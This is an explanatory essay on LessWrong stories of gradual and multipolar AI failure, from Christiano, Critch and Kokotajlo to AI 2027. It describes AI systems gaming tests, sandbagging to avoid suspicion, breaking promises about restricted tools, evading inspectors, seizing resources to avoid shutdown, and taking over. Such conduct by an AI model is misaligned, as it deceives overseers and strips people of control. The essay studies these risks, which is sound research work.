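# Gradual and multipolar AI failure stories on LessWrong

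## The standard takeover story and Paul Christiano's 2019 alternative

LessWrong is an online forum, founded in 2009, whose members write about reasoning and the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. For years, the dominant story there of how AI might end human control involved a single system that takes its makers by surprise, quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else and then acts unchecked. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this story in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

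The standard story usually involves a fast takeoff. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years. The story is also unipolar, meaning that one AI or AI-enabled power dominates, whereas a multipolar future has several powers. It assumes that intent alignment fails, meaning that the AI isn't trying to do what the person or organization it works for wants.

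Between 2019 and 2022, four works on the forum presented such failures as stories. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described people gradually losing control across a whole economy. Andrew Critch imagined the Production Web, a network of automated companies that trade with one another and stop needing people. Daniel Kokotajlo ran a workshop where participants wrote future histories with dates. Gwern Branwen, by contrast, described a sudden takeover in technical detail.

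In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano summarized the standard takeover story in a sentence and wrote that it is "probably not what failure will look like". He instead offered two linked stories, both of which assume that people fail to solve intent alignment.

### Part I: the whimper

Trial and error only works for goals with measurable results. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob's behaviour and search it for actions that lead him to vote for her. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice has no comparable measure of success, and needs to understand why that help leads to good results. *What failure looks like* lists similar pairs, such as raising a person's reported life satisfaction and actually helping that person live well. The measurable goal in each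 pair is already easier to pursue. Machine learning widens the gap because it can search through a huge number of strategies, and human deliberation has less and less influence on the future by comparison.

People will try to harness this power through proxies, which are measurable quantities, such as profit or reported crime, that stand in for what people care about. In Christiano's police example, automated law enforcement aims to reduce complaints and increase the public's reported sense of security. Eventually it improves these numbers by hiding failures, suppressing complaints, and manipulating or coercing citizens. Similarly, companies that once made a profit by serving customers end up manipulating them and capturing regulators.

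For a while, people notice the damage and repair it by improving the proxies and banning the worst abuses ad hoc. But as the system grows more complex, the repairs become too hard for unaided human reasoning, so people use trial and error for them too. Trial and error needs a measurable goal, so the repairs drift in the same way as the systems they were meant to fix. Eventually, millions of optimisers pursuing simple goals obstruct large attempts at reform.

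Nobody can point to the day this world fails. Many people sense that something has gone wrong, and populist movements push for reform without knowing what to reform. A state that slows AI down falls behind economically and militarily. Educated people remain divided, with some reason, because people really are getting richer for a while and the forces at work look much like ordinary corporate lobbying.

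### Part II: the bang

Part II adds AIs with plans of their own, which Part I does not require. Machine learning tries out enormous numbers of policies, meaning learned ways of choosing what to do, and keeps those that score well on a training objective. Some of these policies may be influence-seeking, meaning that they act to gain and keep power whatever their final goal. If they also understand the world well, they will score well too, because people give influence to systems that do.

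A commenter on the post, Erich Grunewald, found this circular, and asked why a policy's effects on influence would matter if training selects for effects on the score. Christiano gave the example of a policy that wants paperclips in the very long run. It can reason that it needs a good score now to get paperclips later, and training may select it for the good score it then earns. He told another commenter, John Maxwell, that his main worry was that selection during training would produce influence-seeking by itself, rather than that developers would specify a goal for which influence happens to be useful.

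Christiano said he did not know how often influence-seeking would arise. One reason to worry is that many different goals lead to it, while the intended goal is a narrow target. On the other hand, training changes successful policies gradually, so a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it is clever enough to benefit from scheming. Jan Kulveit, another commenter, suggested that influence-seeking might also require more computation than straightforward behaviour, so pressure for efficiency would partly suppress it. Christiano thought influence-seeking was very plausible by default. He thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even after a serious effort to prevent it.

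Weak tests make things worse, because when people give more influence to systems that seem harmless, seeming harmless becomes the best way to gain influence. Any safeguard depends on the inspector knowing something the inspected system does not. Once AI outthinks people, the inspectors must be automated too, and the same training pressures act on the automated inspectors.

In the early years, influence-seeking systems make money for their owners and give sensible policy advice. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company disappears with the money or a law-enforcement system seizes resources to avoid being shut down. People fix these cases, but the better they are at fixing small failures, the less likely they are to experience a medium-sized one that would alarm them into a larger response.

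Then society passes a threshold beyond which it could not recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems stop working as intended at about the same time. From then on, influence-seeking systems stand to gain more from the aftermath of a catastrophe than from continued good behaviour. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack sets off the failure. A few systems go wrong, the disruption spreads, other systems fail because they meet conditions unlike anything in their training, and frightened people add to the failures. *What failure looks like* also allows for a quiet version, in which military leaders issue an order and nothing happens. They panic, but their response depends on the same automated systems.

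Christiano's story assumes that society has deployed AI widely before control fails, which becomes less likely as takeoff gets faster. He wrote that with a fast enough takeoff, his expectations come closer to the standard picture, and the same basic problems play out inside one laboratory instead of across the world.

### Is it stable, and is it new?

The best criticism of the post is in its comments. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about AI risk, doubted that the world of Part I could last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as feeds tuned for clicks. If they had lost the power to undo those harms, he argued, the situation would progress to a near-total loss of control.

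Christiano conceded much of this. He agreed that a robot takeover follows shortly after Part I, perhaps on the order of a year later. He called Part I misleading in that sense, since an onlooker might find the whole period very short. In his example, if there is a Dyson sphere (a shell of solar collectors around a star) in 2050, hardly anyone will care what happened in 2048. He wrote about those last moments because people could still have acted then.

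The disagreement was partly about odds. Christiano thought the most likely outcome was that people solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. The failures he found most realistic were therefore near misses, in which people had built AI that goes a long while without killing anyone or tampering with its sensors. Someone who expects things to go badly by default will imagine cruder failures. The commenter SoerenMind noticed a weak point in Shulman's optimistic branch. A system that is only somewhat aligned may aim at the wrong thing when people ask it to solve alignment, unless they can check its answers. Part I raises the same difficulty about repairs.

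Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, disputed a central step in Part II. He argued that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police one another. As a comparison, he said that every world leader could launch a coup on the same day, and we might not recover, but this isn't likely just because it is possible. Wei Dai, a computer scientist and long-standing member of the forum, replied that something similar had happened in China's warlord era, when many military commanders became warlords without any strong agreement among themselves. Dai thought today's leaders hold back because most of them prefer the power they already have to anything they could do after a coup.

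Ngo then narrowed his claim, saying that coordination against humanity looked difficult to him if each system has about as much power as a company does now, and fairly easy if each has as much as a country. The warlord example fits the second case better, since those commanders already had armies and territory. Much therefore depends on how much power people give individual systems before anything goes wrong, which the post does not settle. Wei Dai also pointed out that peace would be little comfort if the systems kept it only because they expected to end up with most of the universe anyway.

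Tobias Baumann, who writes about how to reduce future suffering, asked why AI should make any of this worse. He argued that human organisations already chase what they can measure, that people usually keep ambitious companies in check to some degree, and that a truly general intelligence should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano replied that machine learning mostly means a few technologies that try many things and do more of what works. He granted that AI need not favour measurable goals. Part I is therefore a forecast about one family of methods, and a change in how developers train AI could overturn it.

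Kokotajlo observed that Part II follows the same sequence as Bostrom's story, which is the point that matters most for calling the post an alternative. In Bostrom's story, an AI prepares covertly while behaving well, stops behaving well in a "treacherous turn", and takes over. In Part II, systems gain influence by gaming tests, their incentives change, and leaders discover that nobody obeys them. Zack M. Davis later described Part II as the classic treacherous turn spread piecemeal over many systems in society. Christiano also moved closer to Bostrom's story. In a later remark, which the commenter Mau quoted under the post, he counted the catastrophic versions of Part I as a kind of misaligned power-seeking, and called such power-seeking "the main way the problem is locked in".

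That remark largely answers Shulman. If bad proxies were the only problem, people could still change course, at least in principle, so something else has to stop them. If that is power-seeking AI, Part I mostly describes the conditions under which Part II happens. The route to takeover still differs from the standard picture because it involves many systems in ordinary institutions, after years of wide and profitable use, and people see small failures along the way.

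### Proxies in today's AI systems

The proxies developers use to train and test AI already diverge from what they are meant to measure. Developers can't score a model directly on good work, so they score it on tests that stand in for it. The safety group Redwood Research notes in *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* that current models routinely write the answers to test cases into their code, train on the test set and play down problems, all to score well.

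*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) collects more deliberate examples. When the evaluation group METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained access to the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately degraded solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A good score then doesn't show that the work is good, much as Christiano's police force reduces complaints without reducing crime.

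Some evidence also hints that repairs can drift as Christiano feared. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Schoen and colleagues (2025), in which training meant to make a model better aligned generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. They treat this as only preliminary support.

In each of these small cases, people could still check more than the score and notice what had happened. Part I becomes a catastrophe only when they no longer can. It also relies on large-scale manipulation of voters, investors and officials, and a model that cheats on a coding test is poor evidence for that.

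### From seeking reward to seeking influence

For Part II the most direct evidence concerns reward-seeking: a model forms a view of what its grader, the process that scores its outputs, will reward, and acts on that view. Højmark and colleagues, who work at the safety laboratory Apollo Research and at OpenAI, set out to measure it, and summarised the work in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). The difficulty is that a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. So the researchers pulled the two apart. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents the grader likes some feature $f$ of computer code and another authority, such as the users, likes its opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the preferences. The measure is

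$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $G$ is the grader, $D$ the other authority, and each rate is how often that copy's code shows the feature. A large positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

They applied this to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement-learning run, in which the model is rewarded for successful outputs. The run was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, while its response to conflicts between other authorities changed comparatively little. The features were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, so the trend is hard to explain as a considered view about good code.

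In a second, higher-stakes experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. In the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents had taught it that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they had taught it that the grader rewards honesty. For an early snapshot the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap between the two conditions grew from 16 points to 78. Both early figures were well below that snapshot's normal rate, probably because the documents made honesty more salient in general, so the gaps are more informative than the levels.

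It is unclear whether other models follow the same path. In December 2026, vigji tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after this sort of training, and the effect did not replicate (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). The o3 result may depend on the scale or content of OpenAI's training.

Other work asks why such a trait would spread at all, which is the part of Christiano's argument that he left to intuition. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form this reads

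$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}},$$

so the average level of a trait $z$ changes according to how closely the trait goes along with reproductive success $w$. In training, reward plays the part of success. One test used a toy model with a fixed table of prompts and answers, in which reward depended on a hidden quality and the trait was correlated with that quality. Traits that went along with reward became more common, traits that went against it became rarer, and the equation tracked the curves very well. A trait can therefore spread without anyone choosing to reward it. This is how Christiano thought influence-seeking would get in, provided that influence-seekers do in fact score better than the alternatives.

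Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a formal framework for measuring these pressures. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the hypothesis that variety in training strengthens them. In that model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate, however improbable it is at the start. If that holds for real models, gradual training is less reassuring than Christiano found it, because a rare habit of thought can come to dominate if it is useful across many tasks.

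Reward-seeking differs from influence-seeking. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another aim, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. The second is Christiano's influence-seeker. Their measurement cannot distinguish the two, because both do what the grader seems to want while it is watching. The first kind of model could do real harm by deceiving people for a better score or, at the extreme, by trying to seize the scoring process. But if it only wants a good score on its current task, it has no evident reason to behave well for years and wait for society to become helpless.

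Researchers at Redwood Research treat reward-seeking as one of a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluation. Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* calls it "far from certain" that such motives will arise, and *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says its analysis of how they might lead to human disempowerment is inherently speculative. The o3 experiments do support one step of Part II fairly well, the claim that tests reward seeming harmless. If a model is honest because it believes the grader is checking for honesty, more training against dishonesty may only teach it more about what the grader checks. To find an influence-seeker, researchers would have to see what a model does when it believes that no grader can affect it any longer, and that belief is much harder to instil than a preference for double quotation marks.

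## Andrew Critch's stories of competing automated companies and armies

In March 2021, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who had earlier worked as an algorithmic stock trader, posted *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* on LessWrong. He looked for the danger from AI in the way companies, countries and machines compete, whereas researchers who test for reward-seeking look for it inside a single model.

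A robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, tends to lead to the same result no matter who carries out its steps. Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. Different people can lead at different times, so it is also agent-agnostic. Anyone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than that friend's. Critch thought that, similarly, aligning or shutting down one AI system or company might not stop a dangerous process, and might be harder than changing the incentives that all systems and companies face.

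### The Production Web

In version 1a of the Production Web, technology companies sell software that studies a firm's cash flows, messages and working relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can manage their staff directly. Firms that don't use the software fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry, replacing managers and sometimes chief executives.

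The most automated firms negotiate fastest, so they trade more and more with one another. Firms in materials, construction, property and utilities link up with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, and this network can soon run without input from any outside company. One member adapts the management software to do engineering, including upgrading itself. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

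Waiting for human-run banks now wastes the firms' time, so they switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Each firm roughly maximises production in its sector, but its real objective lies in a large, opaque network of parameters that developers tuned during the early boom. Board members can't tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them. The courts can't help, because antitrust cases depend on whether consumers are better off, and goods are very cheap. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the factories for basic needs and cannot stop them. The factories then use up or destroy resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

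Critch then retold the story with the parts rearranged. In version 1b, coding assistants come first, and engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In version 1c, some banks automate to keep up with the companies, and governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend and how society benefits. Some countries relax these rules to attract business, their economies boom, and stricter countries follow or become less significant. Eventually, a government could shut down the companies only by fighting a civil war against them and the people who depend on them.

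The ending stays the same because competitive pressure works as a control loop. Whichever job or institution is slowest becomes the next one worth automating, and anyone who holds back loses ground to someone who doesn't. Critch wrote all three versions and assumed in each that competition beats every attempt to restrain it, so they can't show that the ending is robust. But if that assumption is right, they show that the order in which jobs disappear matters little.

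In a review reprinted in *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*, Adam Shimi, who mentored newcomers to alignment research, called the post one of the most important ever written on AI doom scenarios, but he doubted its assumption that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may rebel. Shimi expected that more work on the scenarios could resolve most of these objections. Even so, governments would have longer to act if the changes happened more slowly.

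The fast versions remove that time. In Flash War, two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons and commit to all-out retaliation if the AI detects an attack. One system malfunctions, and the war kills everyone. The outcome is the same whether machines launch the weapons or people launch them because of a machine's false report, since both countries rely on deterring threats with threats. In version 1d of the Production Web, a company releases free software for automated organisations that arrange business deals and take a cut in its digital currency. By day 150, these organisations have arrangements with almost every major company. They win over the public with free houses and favourable news, and in the second year three of them start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. People die out as in the slow versions.

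### Would aligned companies do this?

In a comment on the post, Christiano asked why any firm would maximise production if its AI were aligned with its shareholders. Competition can force a firm to produce and invest as much as possible, but it doesn't determine what the owners eventually do with the proceeds. An aligned firm would also automate fully, join the trading network and produce about as efficiently as the others. When food and oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. Christiano couldn't see where in the story the aim of benefiting shareholders disappears.

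In Critch's account, an automated chief executive at first meets regularly with its board, which corrects its decisions. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the machine to act more and more without them. The machine may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to proceed. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to agree to slow down, and Critch pointed to antitrust law as an obstacle. In his account, the law also fails to protect people from these companies, because it does not penalize them for selling cheaply. A commenter posting as tkgilbert thought that preventing such failures might require new grounds for enforcing antitrust law against AI firms.

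Christiano considered this automated executive a clear case of misalignment. It keeps the board happy with each decision while drifting away from what the board really wants, which is the failure alignment research tries to prevent. He would expect the same result if companies made no progress on alignment and put existing systems in charge.

The disagreement was partly about the word "alignment." Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree and warned against rounding "nearly aligned" up to "aligned," since $1^{1{,}000{,}000}$ is 1 but $0.9999^{1{,}000{,}000}$ is practically zero. The comparison holds only if small errors compound and nobody corrects them, and the board meetings were meant to correct them.

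Another commenter suggested that the answer depends on how much effort those meetings take. If a small team can correct the machine in a couple of days, it is only slightly misaligned, and the rivalry between boards is mostly to blame. If correcting it takes a large part of the effort that went into training it, the machine itself is the problem. Critch's account requires something in between, where boards would do the work in a calmer market but no board dares to do it unless its rivals do too.

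Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, thought that solving alignment might largely solve the bargaining problem too, because people with AI that faithfully helps them could use it to cooperate with their rivals' AI. Critch was less willing to wait for that and wanted more new researchers to study cooperation between companies and countries. He expected technology companies to work on alignment anyway, because they want products that do what they ask.

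### Savings rates and great powers

The dispute also turned on how quickly an owner who looks after people would fall behind one who only wants to grow. Christiano thought extremely slowly. In his example, the average party in the economy saves 99% of its income, while one party saves 95% and spends the rest. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, then by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that party's share of it has changed by a factor of

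$$10{,}000^{0.95/0.99-1} = 10{,}000^{-0.04/0.99} \approx 0.69.$$

It has lost about 31% of its original share but is still nearly 6,900 times richer than when it started. Christiano had estimated that the share would fall by about half, so the smaller loss strengthens his argument. The share would halve only if the economy grew about 28-million-fold.

The example assumes that everyone earns the same return on savings, but Critch worried that returns would differ. He imagined a subculture that values only growth and makes its own society more productive, so that a rival society copies it to keep up. Each advantage would be too small to alarm a regulator, but the advantages would add up over time. If looking after people cut the growth rate of an owner's wealth by a fifth, the same calculation would leave $10{,}000^{-0.2}$, or about 16% of the original share. Christiano asked why people who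 care about human flourishing but still invest for influence should be at any such disadvantage. Critch answered that such people would often find it easiest to gain influence by investing in the growth-minded groups or copying them. Those groups would then cooperate with one another and eventually win. Christiano still wanted to know what had made those groups better at gaining influence. Without an estimate of that advantage, Critch's scenario is possible but can't be treated as a forecast.

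Carl Shulman, who had doubted that Christiano's Part I could last, argued that a few great powers could stop the race. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world economy of over $130 trillion. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons than imminent extinction. They have also avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If their AI advisers were aligned enough not to lie about what was coming, leaders would learn that they were about to die with everyone else. There are few enough of these powers to make a bargain feasible, and they are far enough ahead of smaller rivals to keep it without being overtaken.

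Shulman added that this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers before those powers acted. He also thought the US and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but that they probably wouldn't. He found it very hard to see how Critch's stories could happen without an extreme failure to align individual systems.

One commenter tried to construct such a case from Flash War. Two governments hand military decisions to AI systems that are loyal but bad at deterrence. The systems recommend hair-trigger threats in good faith, and the threats start a war too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman doubted that leaders would give such incompetent systems so much control, since an AI powerful enough to run a nuclear arsenal should be able to forecast the danger. The commenter replied that leaders have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Shulman's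 argument is probably weaker against Flash War than against the Production Web, because Flash War requires one misjudgement about a machine's competence, while the Production Web requires governments to ignore years of warnings.

Critch estimated a 10% or greater chance that two or more cultures would keep giving up control of their technology until humanity died out, and at most about a 3% chance of a unipolar takeover. Both figures had fallen significantly over roughly three years, because computer scientists were discussing bad outcomes more openly and governments were pressing to regulate the industry.

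### A similar ending through failed alignment

A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). "Outer" refers to the goal that training rewards. The AI systems in this story learn that goal correctly, but it is the wrong goal. They try to produce outcomes that people will judge to be good, even in hindsight, which is another proxy, though a much better one than profit or reported crime.

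AI runs factories, makes investments and designs weapons. Eventually people can no longer follow what it is doing, so they judge it by results. Early failures are easy to spot. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the messages coming out of it look fine. People respond by penalising anything that later turns out to be fraud and adding more cameras, auditors and sensors.

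This works for a long time. When criminals become able to rob and kidnap with untraceable drones, new rules make someone answer for every attack, and treaties between states hold. But machines eventually build the sensors and run the audits, and people can no longer tell real warnings from false ones. Finally, machines corrupt the sensors, seize the data centres and replace the training data with permanent good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

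In this story, Christiano made people cooperate better, alignment harder, and the outcome worse than he expected in reality. Rivalry still matters, because neither the US nor China can halt the boom alone without becoming militarily irrelevant. But the machines all pursue the appearance of success, and together they achieve it. Christiano stressed that none of them is trying to help people and failing because of how the machines interact.

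Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, thought that both men's stories relied on failures of alignment and coordination, and that largely fixing either problem would make the stories implausible. Critch agreed. On that reading, both men describe much the same catastrophe and disagree mainly about which failure researchers can do more to prevent.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 academic paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues, makes a related argument. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. Companies need workers, states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI does this work better or more cheaply, these systems lose much of their reason to keep serving human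 interests.

As people lose influence in one area, their losses in the others get worse. Companies that depend less on workers can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. A state that collects most of its revenue from automated industry has less reason to listen to its citizens, who then find it harder to regulate the companies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence this way without any AI plotting to take it. In Critch's stories, governments mostly just fall behind, and this argument adds a reason they might also stop trying to keep up.

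The best reply is one Shulman had already given Critch, that people with honest and capable AI advisers would hear about the danger while they still had votes, property and armies, and could change the rules. This is a strong reply to the worry about human extinction, which no leader wants, but a weaker one to the worry that ordinary people will lose power, because a leader's faithful adviser helps the leader. A government that no longer needs its citizens might understand the situation and not want to reverse it. Citizens would have to act on their own advisers' warnings while they still had bargaining power.

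### Competition in today's AI

In *Moloch's Bargain*, Batu El and James Zou (2025) tested Critch's competitive pressure on a small scale. Moloch is the blogger Scott Alexander's name for the forces that keep people in a system everyone hates. El and Zou had language models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Language models playing the audiences chose between competing texts. El and Zou then trained the writing models on what had won over the audiences.

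In the sales setting, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. This happened even though the models were explicitly told to remain truthful.

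These results partly support both sides of the 2021 dispute. As Critch would expect, competition made the models behave worse although nobody asked them to deceive. But a model that deceives after its user tells it to be truthful is also misaligned in Christiano's ordinary sense. The experiment leaves out most of what restrains real sellers, since a simulated customer can't return a bad product or sue. It supports the early part of the Production Web, where winning business diverges from serving people, but provides little evidence about whether institutions could bring the two back in line.

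Version 1b of Critch's story matches real events most closely. It begins with software that turns engineers' instructions into code, which many programmers now use. In the story, engineers then let the software manage their projects too, and it replaces them in nearly every industry.

The later steps of the story have not happened. No network of companies can run without people, and software has not replaced the workforce across whole industries. Human boards and executives can still override decisions made by their software, and governments can still shut companies down.

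## Futures written step by step: Kokotajlo's workshop and Gwern's takeover story

Christiano and Critch left most dates and numbers out of their stories, so it is hard to tell when events have diverged from them. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, wanted stories that people could check. In June 2021, he and Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts ran a two-day online workshop for writing vignettes, which are short, concrete future histories of AI with dates.

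### Draft, attack, revise

In *Vignettes workshop*, Kokotajlo (2021) described a procedure in which participants write plausible future histories, criticize the implausible parts of each other's drafts, revise their own and repeat. His sample criticisms included "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" and the question of why and how twenty nations would promise each other not to build AI agents. Participants didn't need literary talent or realistic views about the future, because the criticism would improve whatever they brought.

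AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) lists the aims of the wider effort. The first was to check that abstract views about AI have plausible concrete versions. Someone who expects a treaty to prevent a catastrophe has to write down the steps by which that happens, as does someone who expects extinction. The organisers also hoped to notice recurring themes and to make people's thinking less biased by covering more possible futures.

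The method favours neither gradual nor sudden failure, and a vignette need not end in an AI takeover. In one vignette, posted by a commenter under the announcement *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, AI learns to produce convincing ideologies on demand. Ideologues crowd researchers out of universities, neighbours fight small civil wars, and society struggles to make chips as good as the old ones. Society also loses the technology for generating ideologies, then stagnates for many years before people take up scientific thought again.

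AI Impacts planned to revise each story until criticisms of its realism mostly stopped. Critics may stop objecting because a story is sound, or because they share the author's assumptions. AI Impacts also had no systematic way of choosing which scenarios to write, and even when a story survives good criticism, the procedure shows only that it is plausible, not how likely it is.

### "What 2026 looks like"

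Kokotajlo's contribution, *What 2026 looks like*, appeared in August 2021 and became the workshop's best-known product. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 taking that history as given, and continued year by year to 2026. He complained that most authors know their ending and arrange the story to reach it, whereas real events don't unfold toward a chosen ending. That complaint could also apply to Critch's versions of the Production Web, which all end in the same catastrophe.

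In terms of probability, the method breaks a long history into yearly steps $h_1, \dots, h_n$:

$$P(h_1, \dots, h_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(h_t \mid h_1, \dots, h_{t-1}).$$

A story can be unlikely even if each step in it is likely. If each of the five years had an 80% chance of going roughly as written, given the years before it, the whole story would have a $0.8^5$ chance, or about 33%. An author who always picks the most likely next year also writes a future with no surprises, although in this example a future with at least one surprise is twice as likely. Kokotajlo expected reality to diverge quickly from his story. He challenged anyone who criticized him for this to produce an equally detailed story from 2021 that had done better.

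Reality stayed closer to Kokotajlo's story than he expected. *Evaluating what 2026 looks like so far* (February 2025) scored 35 predictions from the chapters on 2022 to 2024. Across the three years, 19 were correct, 9 were partly correct or ambiguous, and 7 were wrong. Accuracy fell from seven out of nine for 2022 to seven out of sixteen for 2024. The scoring took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, so the exact totals matter less than the pattern. Technical claims did better than claims about society, and the errors about AI's abilities tended to be underestimates.

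The story's prediction about AI agents has probably held up best. In the chapter on 2025, developers stop competing to build bigger models and instead let them run longer before answering, in "bureaucracies" where several models or copies pass work to one another. By 2026, these systems have become assistants that do paid work. Clara Collier (2026) went through the story with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, and both thought it had got the arrival of assistants right. In the story, hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and Kokotajlo said the real number was already in the billions.

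Kokotajlo was wrong about how developers would build the assistants. In the story, they train language models on games, and the breakthrough comes in 2025 when an AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts. An AI called Cicero reached roughly that level in 2022, against opponents who did not know they were playing a machine. Cicero did not lead to the assistants, which developers built by training models on mathematics, coding and web research. Kokotajlo predicted the result and its rough date while being mistaken about the steps that led to it, which is awkward for a method meant to test whether each step makes sense.

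The story's predictions about chips had mixed results. In the story, the United States and China use export controls to fight over chips in 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out that the American restrictions came in late 2022. New factories ease the chip shortage in the story's 2024, but Collier noted that the real shortage got worse. According to *Evaluating what 2026 looks like so far*, seven new chip factories opened between 2022 and 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones.

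The story was most wrong about propaganda. In it, by 2026, AI-driven persuasion and censorship have split the internet into separate territories for the Western left, the Western right, China and Russia, and a Christian coalition has its own email, payments and social network. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had basically got this wrong, though he remained unsure how much hidden influence bots have. He suggested that he had extrapolated from 2021, when technology companies openly leaned left and moderated accordingly, and that this trend had then reversed.

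The story also contains a small version of Christiano's failing proxies. In 2024, developers reward a chatbot for long conversations, it starts stalling to prolong them, and they fix the reward. The AIs at this stage make obvious mistakes and don't cleverly deceive anyone. In 2025, researchers create situations that tempt models to betray people, but the results persuade nobody because other set-ups produce the opposite behaviour. Collier remarked that such confusing results, and arguments about them, were common in the real 2025.

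In a later comment under *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo said that AI takes over in his unfinished draft of 2027. He had stopped at 2026 because takeover was difficult and confusing to write about. He worried that readers who expected advanced AI to be decades away had found the published chapters reasonable without noticing where they led. A good score for 2022 to 2026 is evidence that he understood where the technology was going, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people would lose control of it, since nobody loses control in the part he published.

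### "AI 2027"

In April 2025, Kokotajlo returned to the story with a team that included the blogger Scott Alexander and the forecaster Eli Lifland. They based *AI 2027* on extrapolated trends, war games, feedback from experts and Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI. He told Collier that the method was much the same as in 2021.

The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that represents the leading American developers. It builds a series of AI agents, uses them to speed up its own research, and keeps the best ones for internal use. In 2027, its staff find evidence that their most capable system is working against them, while a Chinese rival is only months behind. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company continues development and the AI eventually kills humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, it returns to systems that people can monitor more easily and aligns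 their successors, which leaves a small group of people with enormous power.

The scenario was widely read outside LessWrong. Its website drew about a million visitors in the first weeks, and US Vice President JD Vance said he had read it.

The best-known criticism of its timeline model came in June 2025 from titotal, a physicist who writes under a pseudonym. Part of the model extrapolates the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need for them. In one version, each doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the doubling before. If the first takes $d$ months, infinitely many doublings fit into

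$$d\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \cdots) = \frac{d}{1-0.9} = 10d$$

months. With a first doubling of five months, AI could handle tasks of any length after fifty months, almost regardless of what it could do at the start. titotal objected that this assumption, for which the evidence was thin, did much of the work in producing an early date.

Lifland conceded and corrected some errors, but defended the assumption of faster-than-exponential growth. He argued that an AI that can do whatever people can do should have no upper limit on the length of its tasks, so the curve has to bend upward eventually. This makes a bend likely at some point but doesn't show that it has begun, and the forecast date depends on when it begins. In December 2025 the team published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than the April forecast.

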